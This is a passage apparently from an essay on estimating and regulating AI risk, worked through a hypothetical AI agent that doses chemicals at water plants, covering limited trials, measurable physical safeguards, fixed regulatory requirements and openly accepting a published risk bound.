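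Finding the right question is harder for AI in general. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would change their estimates of AI risk, and collected 75. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests that the American government extend its terrorism-insurance exercise to severe AI risks. This would probably help more with estimating losses than with estimating probabilities.

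The company could limit exposure by running the agent at only two plants for one month. If the risk were proportional to use, the chance of a poisoning would be about one in 130,000, which would meet the limit if the company did nothing else that year. But some flaws cause harm on the first day, and a shorter trial doesn't reduce the risk from those in proportion. The trial would also add very little to what the company learned from 20 plants in a year.

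The company could add a safeguard whose effect someone can measure, such as tanks too small to hold enough chemical to poison 100 people. If 300 random inspections found no plant using a larger tank, the regulator could assume that plants use one no more than 1% of the time. Provided the wrong tank isn't more likely when other things go wrong, the bound falls a hundredfold, to about one in 110,000. The smaller tank is so effective because it protects people even if the company has completely misunderstood the agent. A general-purpose model that millions of people use for different things has no obvious equivalent, which is one reason such low figures are harder to support for AI.

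Whatever risk the company calculates, the regulator can impose fixed requirements, such as forbidding the agent to run without the valve or insisting that no single fault can cause an overdose. These requirements don't show that the risk is below one in 100,000, so they wouldn't satisfy a law that requires proof of that.

If the law allows exceptions, the regulator might accept the risk openly, deciding that cleaner water or lower bills justify a risk that could be as high as one in 1,000. It should publish the bound, its reasons and a date for reconsidering the decision, and ask the people who drink the water whether they accept the risk. Véliz told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk from AI aren't the ones making the decisions. The worst choice would be to approve the agent on this evidence and announce that it meets the limit of one in 100,000, because the public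 would then bear a risk that nobody had told them about.
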